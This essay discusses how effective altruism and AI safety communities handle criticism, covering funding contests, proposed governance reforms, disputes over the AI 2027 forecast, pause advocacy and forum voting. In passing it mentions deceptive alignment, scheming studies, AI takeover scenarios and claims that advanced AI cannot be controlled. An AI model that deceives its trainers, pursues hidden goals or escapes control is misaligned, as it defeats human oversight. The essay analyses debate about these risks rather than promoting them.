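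Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and divided $225,000 among six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Two entries won $50,000 each. In one, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. In the other, Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that would outpace its safety training. Another winner put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, below 1 percent by default. A fourth argued that AI trained by imitation is probably safe.

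At least four of the six winners challenged reasons for expecting powerful AI soon or for expecting it to be disastrous. Open Philanthropy, which was spending heavily to prevent an AI catastrophe, paid for arguments that it might be overestimating the danger. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The institute already had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it in December 2022.

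### What changed afterwards

The clearest practical result came from an entry that won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell's estimate for deworming took too little account of how the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would make deworming look less cost-effective. It estimated that an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants, and said the critique would probably affect some future funding. The judges were less sure of the entry's method, which might exaggerate the fading.

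If the redirected money had done 10 percent more good elsewhere, the correction would have been equivalent to $200,000 to $800,000 in new donations, which is more than the contest's total prize money. Not all of that value can be credited to the contest, because the critique might have been published anyway.

Bates won 25 times as much, but the judges weren't sure that his findings should change any of GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell kept working on the problem he had raised, and a post under the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* topic covers how it planned to handle uncertainty in its models. Other entrants had also complained about uncertainty, so this work wasn't due to Bates alone. Another post under the same topic responds to an entry about iron fortification in India.

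Some influential entries did not win prizes. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique of how EA recruits people, narrowly missed one. One Forum user said it had changed their mind more than any other post on the subject.

Any effect of the AI Worldviews Contest is harder to find. Schukraft named no forecast or grant that an entry had changed. He wrote that the judges had sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and he warned researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted. The funder still gives more for AI safety than anyone else, so the sceptics evidently didn't persuade it that the danger was negligible. They may have changed its estimates somewhat before later developments in AI changed them again.

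Some Forum users anticipated this problem. In the comments under the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues, one user, who had seen people point out problems "and then nothing changes", asked how EA's main institutions planned to act on the critiques. AnonymousEAForumAccount, who won a prize a few weeks later, proposed asking the largest organisations whether they had changed their minds, and asking the critics whether anyone had addressed their concerns. The judges made a similar arrangement for one private entry, though not for every winner. They encouraged its author, Sempere, to report within a year on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if its main claims were still unaddressed.

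One judge, who read 170 of the entries, argued that the most fundamental criticism works too slowly for this. In his view, it makes readers notice slightly different things, and after about three years they have changed but no longer remember why. His example was a 2012 debate between 80,000 Hours staff and some Oxford leftists. He thought the leftists had the weaker case but that EA later moved towards them on systemic change. Another commenter replied that, if so, EA had failed to acknowledge the critics who were right, which discourages others. The judge agreed, but said no single person had decided on the shift, so nobody was clearly responsible for giving credit.

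People may change their minds in ways that leave no trace, but this explanation is also very convenient for anyone who runs a contest, because no one can show that the contest had no influence. The judges could have checked whether their views had changed by writing them down before the contest and again three years later.

### Mowshowitz's objection

*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (Mowshowitz, 2022), Zvi Mowshowitz's entry in the 2022 contest, attacked the contest itself. He loved the question about changing the judges' minds but thought the rest of the announcement undermined it. The organisers had also listed seven virtues to look for in an entry, such as being constructive, focused and aware of existing replies. Mowshowitz argued that judges can just ask themselves whether an essay changed their minds, and that scoring the virtues separately rewards people for ticking boxes.

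He particularly disliked the request for constructive entries that recommend "some specific, realistic action", because finding a fault and fixing it are different jobs, and people who can see a problem but not a solution will keep quiet. He also thought the suggested formats, such as fact-checking and evaluating an organisation, left EA's foundations unchallenged. He listed 21 assumptions he thought EA took for granted and said he disagreed with most of them. He concluded that the organisers said they wanted important criticism but asked for the superficial kind, though he didn't think they were doing so deliberately.

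The organisers had already answered some of this. They had said in their announcement that it was fine just to point out a problem, that no entry had to meet every criterion, and that the aim wasn't to make EA look open-minded. Before Mowshowitz's essay appeared, a commenter had suggested judges from outside EA. Moorhouse replied that insiders would show that EA's big organisations took the contest seriously, and that people who knew EA well could best spot underrated critiques. Mowshowitz accepted part of this argument, since a critique that no insider finds persuasive has failed to change insiders' minds. But he thought an all-insider panel would discourage anyone with unwelcome news.

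The judges gave him $1,000. They liked the essay's list of assumptions, though many of them disagreed with it. They complained that the essay was long and offered few recommendations that effective altruists could act on. He had said in the essay that judging criticism by whether it offered such recommendations would count against fundamental criticism. He had also ended with several recommendations, including judging entries only by whether they changed someone's mind. The panel admitted that every judge had a conflict of interest in assessing an essay about the contest.

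The results support him only in part. About $30,000 of the $100,000 awarded to the top winners and runners-up went to three authors who questioned EA's basic outlook: Gloor, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Tyler Alterman, who described escaping from the belief that everything he did had to maximise the good. The rest went to entries about particular models, concepts and organisations. Nobody can say whether that division was unfair without knowing how many entries of each kind were good. But one judge suspected that the more an entry challenged EA's foundations, the less likely it was to recommend anything definite. If so, even unbiased judges would favour less fundamental critiques if they preferred actionable entries.

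Nielsen used "EA judo" for the habit of answering a valid criticism by saying that it only makes EA stronger. An organisation can use a contest in a similar way, citing the prizes as proof that it is open to criticism while leaving the criticised practice unchanged. The deworming case shows that this doesn't always happen.

Mowshowitz later called his essay "largely a failed experiment" that hadn't changed minds. A LessWrong reader disagreed, saying it had aged very well because the contest had done nothing to prevent the FTX disaster and its judges had passed over the entry about conflicts of interest.

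### Cremer's proposed reforms

Carla Zoe Cremer thought the movement needed new institutions more than essays. After several funders offered to support critical work, she sent them *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of proposed changes she prepared with comments from Luke Kemp. She later wrote that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting any of the changes adopted, and that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on the essay contest while leaving everything important as it was.

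Several later developments resemble her proposals, at least loosely:

| Proposal | Nearest later development |
|---|---|
| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers in EA organisations | Laws in California and the EU protect some whistleblowers at AI companies |
| Detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking | The British branch of Effective Ventures has required new trustees to declare conflicts since October 2022 |
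| Each organisation halves its reliance on EA funders within five years | Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is falling, but mostly because other donors close to the community are giving more |
| Groups of experts and randomly chosen members decide on grants within five years | Panels of evaluators advise the donors behind SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| A standing red team | SFF has nine outside organisations that comment on disputed grants but have no vote |

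None of these developments clearly came from Cremer's list. The FTX collapse, new laws and new donors explain them at least as well, and most fall well short of what she asked for. Her five-year deadlines run until about 2027.

She also wanted a yearly online forum where members could raise and vote on worries about central organisations, which would promise in advance to address the most popular ones. She was less sure about a more ambitious idea, a "counter foundation" that would pay for investigative journalism and research critical of EA. Independent people would run it, and its minimum budget would rise with EA's other spending. If that minimum were 0.1 percent of the roughly $2 billion that EA-guided organisations moved in 2025, critics would get $2 million a year, or about 17 times the prize money of the 2022 contest. But a permanent body of critics would have its own bias, because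 it would need to keep finding faults to justify its budget.

### Whose money is it?

The main argument against letting members decide on grants is that the community doesn't own its donors' money. Moskovitz can give his fortune to whatever he likes, and a vote by effective altruists doesn't oblige him to fund something he would have to answer for in public.

Suppose a vote would choose grants that do 20 percent more good per dollar than the donor's own choices. The change is worth making only if he keeps giving at least five-sixths of what he gave before, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If he cuts his giving by a quarter, the better choices don't make up for the lost money.

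The argument is weaker once a donor has given the money to a charity, because the money then belongs to the charity and its trustees have to use it for the charity's purposes. The trustees could consult a random sample of members, although the money doesn't belong to those members either.

It's also unclear who should vote. One critic of Cremer's proposals pointed out that most people don't care whether charity is effective, so the most democratic form of EA would be to stop doing EA. Someone else suggested limiting the vote to people inside a charity, who know the subject. But if a community has attracted people who already agree and lost those who don't, a vote of its members may just repeat its leaders' opinion. Cremer's plan partly allowed for this by giving weight to subject experts and requiring a public exchange of arguments before each vote. She also proposed starting with small sums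 in a safe cause area, which would need only one willing donor.

The ownership argument doesn't apply to her more modest proposals, because an organisation can protect whistleblowers, list its funders on its website and report its conflicts of interest without taking any decision away from the people who pay for its work.

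## How unorthodox views about AI have been received

It is hard to tell whether the AI safety and effective altruism communities mistreat unorthodox views about AI without knowing what their members believe, and those members agree about less than an outsider might guess.

### How much experts disagree

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the usual story, in which an AI whose goals differ from its makers' seizes control of the world. Two rejected it. One of them, Alex Turner, said that language models had not turned out like the genies of older arguments, which misread every wish. A user who asks for a short program in a few words usually gets the one she had in mind. Turner thought that if an AI took over, it would be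 because somebody had told it to. Another interviewee, Nora Belrose, put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of permanent extreme inequality, which worried her more, at about 5 percent.

McLean counted only interviewees who brought a view up, so others may have agreed with Turner without saying so. He also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But he missed people at both ends of the debate, because everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called.

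A more recent survey covered attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, whom the organisers called leaders and key thinkers. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, so some must have given much higher numbers. The median respondent gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. One reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away rarely become leaders in AI safety, so they were unlikely to be at the summit.

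Worry about catastrophe is also common outside the community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts that safety researchers use.

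Some sceptics are probably unconvinced just because they haven't done the reading, and a safety researcher could easily conclude from this pattern that the same is true of sceptics in general. But people who find a subject unconvincing also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so their ignorance may be a result of their scepticism. We also can't learn much from the pattern about sceptics who know the arguments well, and their objections matter most.

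### What insiders mean by insularity

Eight of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members did too little independent thinking. Most of the complaints about insularity were that safety researchers ignored groups such as AI ethicists, academics and social scientists. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the field sought power too much, for example by favouring people already worried about AI when giving out jobs and grants.

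Ngo's example is similar to Cremer's complaint about hiring for value alignment. The other examples are mostly about neglect. A safety researcher who never reads sociology journals loses something, but she isn't punishing the people who write for them.

Academics also ignored the safety researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. In 2023 Krueger explained why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they were too busy or didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. Others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which would make them less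 likely to hear serious objections.

Researchers who avoid academic publishing have a decent excuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Peer reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT write their reviews. But the alternatives are selective too. To join the Alignment Forum, a more exclusive offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough, and suggest posting good work on LessWrong. A researcher whose views LessWrong's voters dislike may therefore find it harder to get in.

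Insularity seems to have harmed some of the research. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals, to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and the critics warned that authors who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret what they see.

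Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. So an outlet that depends on Coefficient can publish a fairly harsh account of the field, although the article criticises the community as a whole, not any particular decision by Coefficient.

### Doubts about takeover and near-term AGI

In late 2023 Belrose and Quintin Pope published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1 percent. Belrose later said the figure excluded deliberate misuse. She also thought humanity's long record of controlling dangerous people was strong evidence that good AIs could control rogue ones.

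People in the field read Pope and Belrose's arguments and answered them. Byrnes (2023) replied at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was much more pessimistic, but welcomed their "substantive and productive discourse" and contrasted it with the personal attacks he saw growing on both sides. Belrose answered him in the comments, where they argued about, among other things, whether brains cleanly separate what they expect from what they want. She didn't concede that point, but each could see exactly where the other disagreed. Pope had also been a top winner in Open Philanthropy's contest.

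The best-documented case concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of its endings, kills everyone. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. *AI 2027* supported the date with a statistical model, which titotal (2025) criticized in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym and did the work in their spare time.

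The model starts from an AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that it can complete 80 percent of the time. In one version the horizon begins at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The total time for n doublings approaches 4.5/0.1 = 45 months as n grows but never passes it. An AI on this curve would therefore complete infinitely many doublings in under four years, whatever its starting horizon. Even an AI that could at first manage only a billionth of a second of work would reach an infinite horizon in the same month. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with the starting horizon cut to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman programmers was still in 2026, although the median moved to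 2035.

A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a reasonable approximation for a while, and the authors switched to another method once the horizon passed a threshold. titotal objected that they had given no good reason to choose this curve over others that fit the same data but make quite different predictions. They had also treated the 10 percent figure as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

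The authors responded well on the whole. Eli Lifland, who had helped build the model, checked titotal's draft for errors. He and Daniel Kokotajlo then paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments and promised to fix a misleading graph. They still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't change their median forecast much, then revised this to say that it plausibly would. titotal called the authors "quite open to critique" and reported no social or professional harm. But titotal has a career in physics, and so has less to fear from AI safety employers than Mara does.

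Readers of titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline forecasts argued about its tone as well as its mathematics. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. A commenter called this an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard that people apply only to the side they disagree with, since *AI 2027* had itself used gripping fiction and a publicity campaign to raise the standing of its views. Someone who had worked on the scenario replied that calling a rival's work "bad" in a title was cruder than anything *AI 2027* had done. Another reader thought a rule against such titles was probably worth having, but noted that it would discourage criticism from outsiders who had never heard of it.

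The team behind *AI 2027* said hundreds of people had reviewed it before publication. Yet a member of the team wrote that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms, because almost none of the reviewers had looked at the write-up of the timeline model, which had received about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. These friendly reviewers had apparently each assumed that somebody else was checking the numbers. The team had not suppressed criticism, since it had sent them the write-up and asked a few forecasters specifically to look at it.

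Oliver Habryka, who had also helped with the project, played down the model's importance, calling it a "semi-random methodology" that only vaguely informed the story. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the model, but agreed that the team had mostly used the final version as a sanity check. If so, refuting the model leaves their forecast mostly intact. It also changes what readers should learn from the forecast, as one LessWrong user pointed out, because many thought the evidence for it was a trend in the data rather than the intuitions of some clever people with a good record.

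Some other modellers agreed with titotal on the details. The post *The practical value of flawed models* called the critique "phenomenal" but still defended the use of imperfect models. Its author had already set the probability of the strange curve to roughly zero in their own runs. A newcomer to the EA Forum asked whether rigour mattered at all when the stakes were so high that almost any warning that went viral was welcome.

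### The claim that nobody could control advanced AI

A few writers think controlling AGI is impossible, not just an unsolved problem. One of them argued on LessWrong that an AGI could not keep its effects within limits safe for people, and said that the researcher Anders Sandberg was working on a mathematical version of the idea.

To show that disaster is practically certain, someone who believes perfect control of AI is impossible must also show that the danger can't shrink fast enough. Most safety researchers would want to see evidence for this step. Suppose the chance of an AI failure that nobody can correct is 1 percent in the first year. If that chance never falls, humanity's odds of getting through 500 years are 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. But if people learn from experience and halve the danger every year, the total risk over all future time is below 2 percent.

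Readers responded to the LessWrong writer with more puzzlement than hostility. One had looked through the writer's work without finding where to start, and asked for a good overview of the argument. Another listed related writing by Yudkowsky and by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This second reader had just given a talk on the subject at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, so versions of this worry can evidently get a hearing even in academia.

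An EA Forum post that defended very pessimistic conclusions was received less favourably. One reader downvoted it, objecting to its scepticism of academic rigour and to its analogy with quantum physics. The reader said the analogy failed because physicists accepted quantum theory after experiments that nothing else could explain, and told the author that people rejected the arguments "not because you are a rogue outsider" but because they found them weak. The reply was blunt, but unlike most downvotes, it gave the author something specific to fix.

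### Campaigning for a pause

Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests and wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Three of the people McLean interviewed thought that calling for such a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. The subject didn't come up in every interview.

Belrose opposed a pause, arguing that researchers would have to test their safety ideas on weak models while it lasted, that progress might be dangerously abrupt once it ended, and that some work would move to places with looser rules. Turner, another opponent, would have preferred slower progress but thought the campaign rested on baseless fears. On the other side, Ben Cottier was pessimistic about finding a good alignment method quickly and wanted researchers to have time to try more approaches. Elmore put the burden of proof on the developers. Unless she could see why AI couldn't cause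 such problems, she would assume that it could, and she found that possibility unacceptable.

In June 2025 Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, that she felt betrayed by a community that had let the AI industry charm and intimidate it. Another user in the thread said that the policy professionals they met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, but invited insiders to correct this impression. If it is accurate, those professionals may be censoring themselves to protect their influence in government, and they may fear officials rather than effective altruists.

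Elmore has also said that Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround" over funding because it wanted Anthropic to win, though that motive is her own inference. In the same exchange she denied that PauseAI US had unusual trouble raising money and named SFF among its funders, so at least one large funder close to the community supports her work.

Members disagreed about whom she was attacking. One told her that her disappointment was really with the minority of effective altruists who want to speed AI up, and that it was inaccurate to say the whole community had betrayed her. She replied that the members who agreed with her weren't the influential ones. Another reader thought her antagonistic tone might help recruit people who had drifted away from EA. The reader wrote that the community supposedly loves criticism but leaves little room to question its key assumptions and organisations, so the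 choice for people with unusual priorities is to "keep your mouth shut" or give those priorities up.

Protest carries a particular risk of guilt by association. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a violent attack whose alleged perpetrator had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Transformer reports that some members of the anti-AI public celebrated it, while AI safety insiders condemned it. After that, a cautious researcher could reasonably want to avoid a mass movement, even if she agreed with its demand.

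### Refusing to work for or trust AI companies

Many safety researchers share at least part of Elmore's distrust of AI companies. Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although worry about safety had helped inspire all three. Three interviewees thought the community was too close to the companies, since researchers who work there have a stake in their employer's success and may have signed contracts limiting what they can say. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

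But most of these critics did not tell people to quit. Filan thought a movement needed some people to press companies from outside and others to influence them from within, and found it hard to say which worked better. Elmore has no such doubts, and an early interview with her, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, has a section telling people who care about safety not to work for the companies building AGI. When Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, she replied "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

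She defended publicly shaming such people to the podcaster Liron Shapira. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira says she also accused him, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz of selling out. He objected to her psychoanalysing people but credited her with raising uncomfortable truths, and he gave her an episode to do it.

The farewell post *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* takes the same position further. Its author tells EA Forum readers that nobody who works for an AI lab can be their friend, except to pass on damaging information or get help with leaving, and that they won't go to parties where they would have to be nice to such people. Here a critic is threatening the majority with a social penalty. The author would say that the penalty is for conduct, not opinion, since a lab employee loses the friendship by taking the job, whatever she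 says about it. SFF could defend withdrawing a grant over a researcher's public statements in much the same way. In both cases, people who hear of the penalty may become more careful about what they admit to thinking.

Members would have to give up more to accept this position than to accept titotal's. Lifland could accept several of titotal's points by editing a web page. According to Transformer, almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. A researcher who accepted the farewell post's argument would have to give some of them up, and perhaps also the hope of a grant from Anthropic's newly rich staff. That is a strong motive to find the argument unconvincing, but the argument might be unconvincing anyway, because safety staff who resign don't stop the company from building AI,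 and their replacements may care less about safety.

### Whether sceptics attract downvotes

Yarrow Bouchard, a frequent critic of AI forecasts on the EA Forum, claims that readers there downvote scepticism about near-term AGI. Bouchard challenged a user whose posts were better received to imagine arguing from a new pseudonymous account, with the same care as usual, that near-term AGI is highly unlikely. Bouchard predicted that the new account would earn much less karma per post. Bouchard also said that readers had downvoted a correct definition of a standard machine-learning term and a comment about a methodological error that the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged and fixed.

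The other user partly agreed. They thought some voters, especially "the LEAST thoughtful 25%", penalise a writer who seems to belong to a hostile outside group and repeats arguments that effective altruists have already answered. They said they were only describing this behaviour, which they expected in most communities built around a set of ideas. They suspected that LessWrong did better, because unpopular opinions there often get upvotes as well as disagreement votes. Bouchard replied that sorting people into insiders and outsiders leads to overconfidence in wrong views, and that questioning somebody's loyalty over a minor disagreement was even worse.

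Here are the scores of some posts and comments on these subjects:

| Piece | What it argued | Score |
|---|---|---|
| titotal | *AI 2027*'s timeline model is badly flawed | 286 |
| Byrnes | Belrose and Pope underestimate the danger | 79 |
| An EA Forum post on worldviews | AI safety work in EA depends on a narrow set of assumptions | 41 |
| Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* | *AI 2027* cites reports that don't support its predictions | 18 |
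| Pope's comment in reply to *Quick takes* | He and Belrose were right | 18 |
| Elmore's comment | EA has let the AI industry charm and intimidate it | 9 |
| *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* | Belrose and Pope are too optimistic | −17 |

These scores are too few to show how a typical sceptic is received, and comments usually attract fewer votes than posts. Byrnes's score comes from the Alignment Forum, while the others come from the EA Forum. titotal and Davies attacked the same forecast within the same community, and one scored about 16 times as high as the other. A commenter on Davies's post found titotal's criticisms "much more concerning". Since both writers were heterodox, heterodoxy can't explain the gap, but quality may explain some of it. The lowest score in the table went to a pessimist who criticised two optimists in a hurried post. Pope's answer to it scored much higher,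 though he admitted he had only skimmed the post.

These scores are evidence against the idea that EA Forum voters reliably punish optimists. They are weaker evidence against Bouchard's view, because titotal's post mostly criticized one model and didn't argue that AGI is decades away, so a reader who expected AGI in 2032 could comfortably upvote it.

Bouchard also argued that people who downvote what they consider bad reasoning will end up downvoting what they disagree with. There is some logic behind this, because a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. A reader who is 90 percent sure that AGI is near should therefore be at least 90 percent sure that any valid argument to the contrary has a false premise, even before she finds it. She will tend to see sceptical posts as flawed even if she tries to be fair. But she can still distinguish an interesting mistake from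 a careless one, as the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest did when they liked essays whose conclusions they rejected.

Bouchard had more success in long conversations than in votes. Of about five people who debated the substance at length over two months, three changed their minds to some extent. Bouchard counted this tiny sample from memory. But if the count is roughly right, the arguments are decent and the main obstacle is getting people to read them, so each downvote does more harm than it would to a writer whose arguments convince nobody.

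### Complaints from both ends

Sceptics and extreme pessimists often describe the same experience. Bouchard describes having to be "nicer to people than they are to you" and still getting complaints about tone. Elmore found the EA Forum's culture and rules so hard to understand that she stopped expecting to change minds there. Yudkowsky's followers have an older grievance, which is that academics ignored them for about twenty years. One commenter on McLean's findings called the field's insularity "essentially a trauma response" to being ignored.

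Angry critics on both sides don't show that a community is about right. Suppose members are comfortable discussing any chance of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 60 percent. Someone who says 1 percent and someone who says 95 percent will both rightly feel unwelcome, and one of them may be right about AI. Careful readers who rejected both arguments on their merits would hear the same two complaints.

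The communities seem to accept a fairly wide range of risk estimates but a narrower range of questions. Belrose's 1 percent estimate got a long and civil reply, Pope's optimistic argument won a prize, and the summit respondents' mean shows that high estimates are common among leaders. In the post on worldviews, an EA Forum user argued that AI safety people readily debate how an AI takeover would happen but find it hard to talk to anyone who doesn't start from the idea of a takeover, and tend to assume that such a person hasn't engaged with the arguments, reasons badly or is in denial. For example, in a debate Kokotajlo asked the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor how he expected the future to unfold. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan later wrote that forecasting by scenario is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview".

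It isn't obvious what Kokotajlo should have done differently. A person deciding whether to spend money on AI safety needs some expectation about the future, whether or not they state it. But a forum that mainly rewards rival forecasts will get few contributions from people who think the forecasts are worthless, and its readers may mistake their absence for agreement. The post had a mild reception. Several readers voted to disagree, and when a newcomer asked them to explain why, the author wrote "Likewise!" The author accepted the one real objection in the comments, that the description didn't fit the wider AI safety community.

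Some of the complaints also reflect ordinary disappointment at losing an argument. The defender of pessimism who relied on quantum physics got a specific answer and could have written a better post. Elmore's case is harder to classify because she wants people to act. Members can answer all her arguments politely without leaving their jobs, which she would probably consider a failure even if they considered it a fair hearing.

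### How progress has changed what counts as unorthodox

The views considered unorthodox have changed quickly, partly because AI has. Nine of McLean's interviewees complained that the case for worrying about AI relied too much on abstract theory, and some of them criticised MIRI's mathematical research. Evan Hubinger defended it, saying that theory had been the best anyone could do before there were capable models to experiment on, though by the time of the interviews he too thought the best work was empirical. Ten years ago, some safety circles might have thought a young researcher unambitious for proposing experiments on language models, but now a researcher with a purely theoretical programme is more likely to have to justify it.

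Opinion on mechanistic interpretability may be shifting in the same way, towards the minority who doubted it early. It was the most popular research direction among the interviewees, with six in favour and two against. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has since called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. By the time Transformer reported his view, Google DeepMind was cutting back some of its work in the area.

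Some reassurances about AI also need re-examining. Two interviewees said that a language model by itself was not very frightening because it had no long-term goals. Companies now run such models as agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, so anyone relying on that argument has to show that it also applies to agents. In universities, safety research has gone from a fringe interest to what Saphra calls a "super, super hot topic", and a computer scientist who dismisses the whole subject may now be the exception in her department.

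AI progress hasn't settled the dispute over *AI 2027*. Early in 2026, titotal argued that the steady exponential trend reported by METR, whose data both sides used, had held up better than the accelerating curve. METR's measurements have since reached the limit of what its test tasks can reliably show, so we can't yet use them to tell which curve was right. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out, but he and his colleagues left the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have taken too long.

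The call to slow down has probably gained the most respectability, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Elmore's demand for a halt imposed from outside goes further than anything a company would propose for itself, but researchers at either company who say that AI is advancing too fast can now cite their employer in support.

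## How the claim of suppression could be tested

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of anecdotes, small polls and the scores of a few posts. Researchers could collect much better evidence, but they would first have to address the argument that suppression makes itself hard to detect.

### What a lack of examples can show

When a reader of *Doing EA Better* asked for examples of work that had gone unpublished out of fear, ConcernedEAs replied that the chilling effect keeps critiques from being published, "so of course there are few examples to point to". They offered two, Cremer and Kemp's paper and their own post, and mentioned commenters who had kept quiet for fear of losing EA funding. The reader had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp got the reception they described, and thought it somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that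 critics need one.

Bayes' rule shows how little a shortage of criticism can settle. Suppose someone starts out thinking that suppression is as likely to be common as rare. If it is common, she expects to see few deep critiques with probability 0.8, because critics keep quiet. If it is rare, she still expects to see few with probability 0.6, because most people are busy or have no fundamental objection. She looks and finds few. Her probability that suppression is common should now be

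(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57 percent.

If she had found many deep critiques instead, the same calculation would have given 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. Anyone who treats silence as evidence of suppression therefore has to treat plentiful criticism as evidence against it. With these numbers, plentiful criticism would be stronger evidence against suppression than silence is for it.

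The reader had instead asked for cases in which fear stopped a critique. Such cases are hard to find, but they are still more likely to turn up if suppression is common. If the chance of finding no convincing case is 70 percent when suppression is common and 95 percent when it is rare, then finding none lowers the probability that suppression is common from 50 percent to 42 percent. ConcernedEAs can therefore explain why a lack of cases is only weak evidence against suppression, but they can't count it as evidence for suppression.

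The claim of suppression becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters assume that every unpublished critique was held back out of fear, every unpopular one was punished and every popular one was shallow. Defenders of the communities can make their own position unfalsifiable by assuming that every unanswered critique was weak and every critic who lost a grant was rude. Both sides could avoid this by agreeing, before they look at any data, on which posts count as deep critiques and which results would change their minds. Similarly, Navaie registered the sampling plan and coding rules for his study of alignment papers in advance, and he plans to have a second person code the papers for the full study.

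### What each explanation predicts

Real penalties, unfounded fear, sorting and correct rejection can each produce a forum with little effective dissent, but we should expect the other evidence to differ in each case.

| Explanation | Ratings of a heterodox text as good as an orthodox one | Later grants and jobs of critics | What members say in private | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real penalties | Lower | Worse than those of similar people who kept quiet | Many hold back | Some people who paid a penalty |
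| Unfounded fear | About the same | About the same | Many hold back | Some people who expected a penalty |
| Sorting | Perhaps lower, because most readers share the orthodox view | About the same | Few hold back | Mostly people who disagreed |
| Correct rejection | About the same | About the same | Few hold back | People of all opinions |

No single column separates all four. In FIRE's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), for example, few American academics reported explicit threats or discipline for their speech, although self-censorship was widespread. Unfounded fear would produce this pattern, but so would a real threat that deters almost everyone from speaking. To tell these apart, one would have to find out what happened to the few who did speak.

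### Rating one argument under several names

The most direct test is to show people the same argument and change only who seems to have written it. Researchers could take Mara's correction of the double-counted estimate and attribute it to a well-known effective altruist in one version and to an unknown outsider in another. Two more versions could use the style of a sociology journal instead of the Forum's. Each reader would see one version, chosen at random, and rate the argument.

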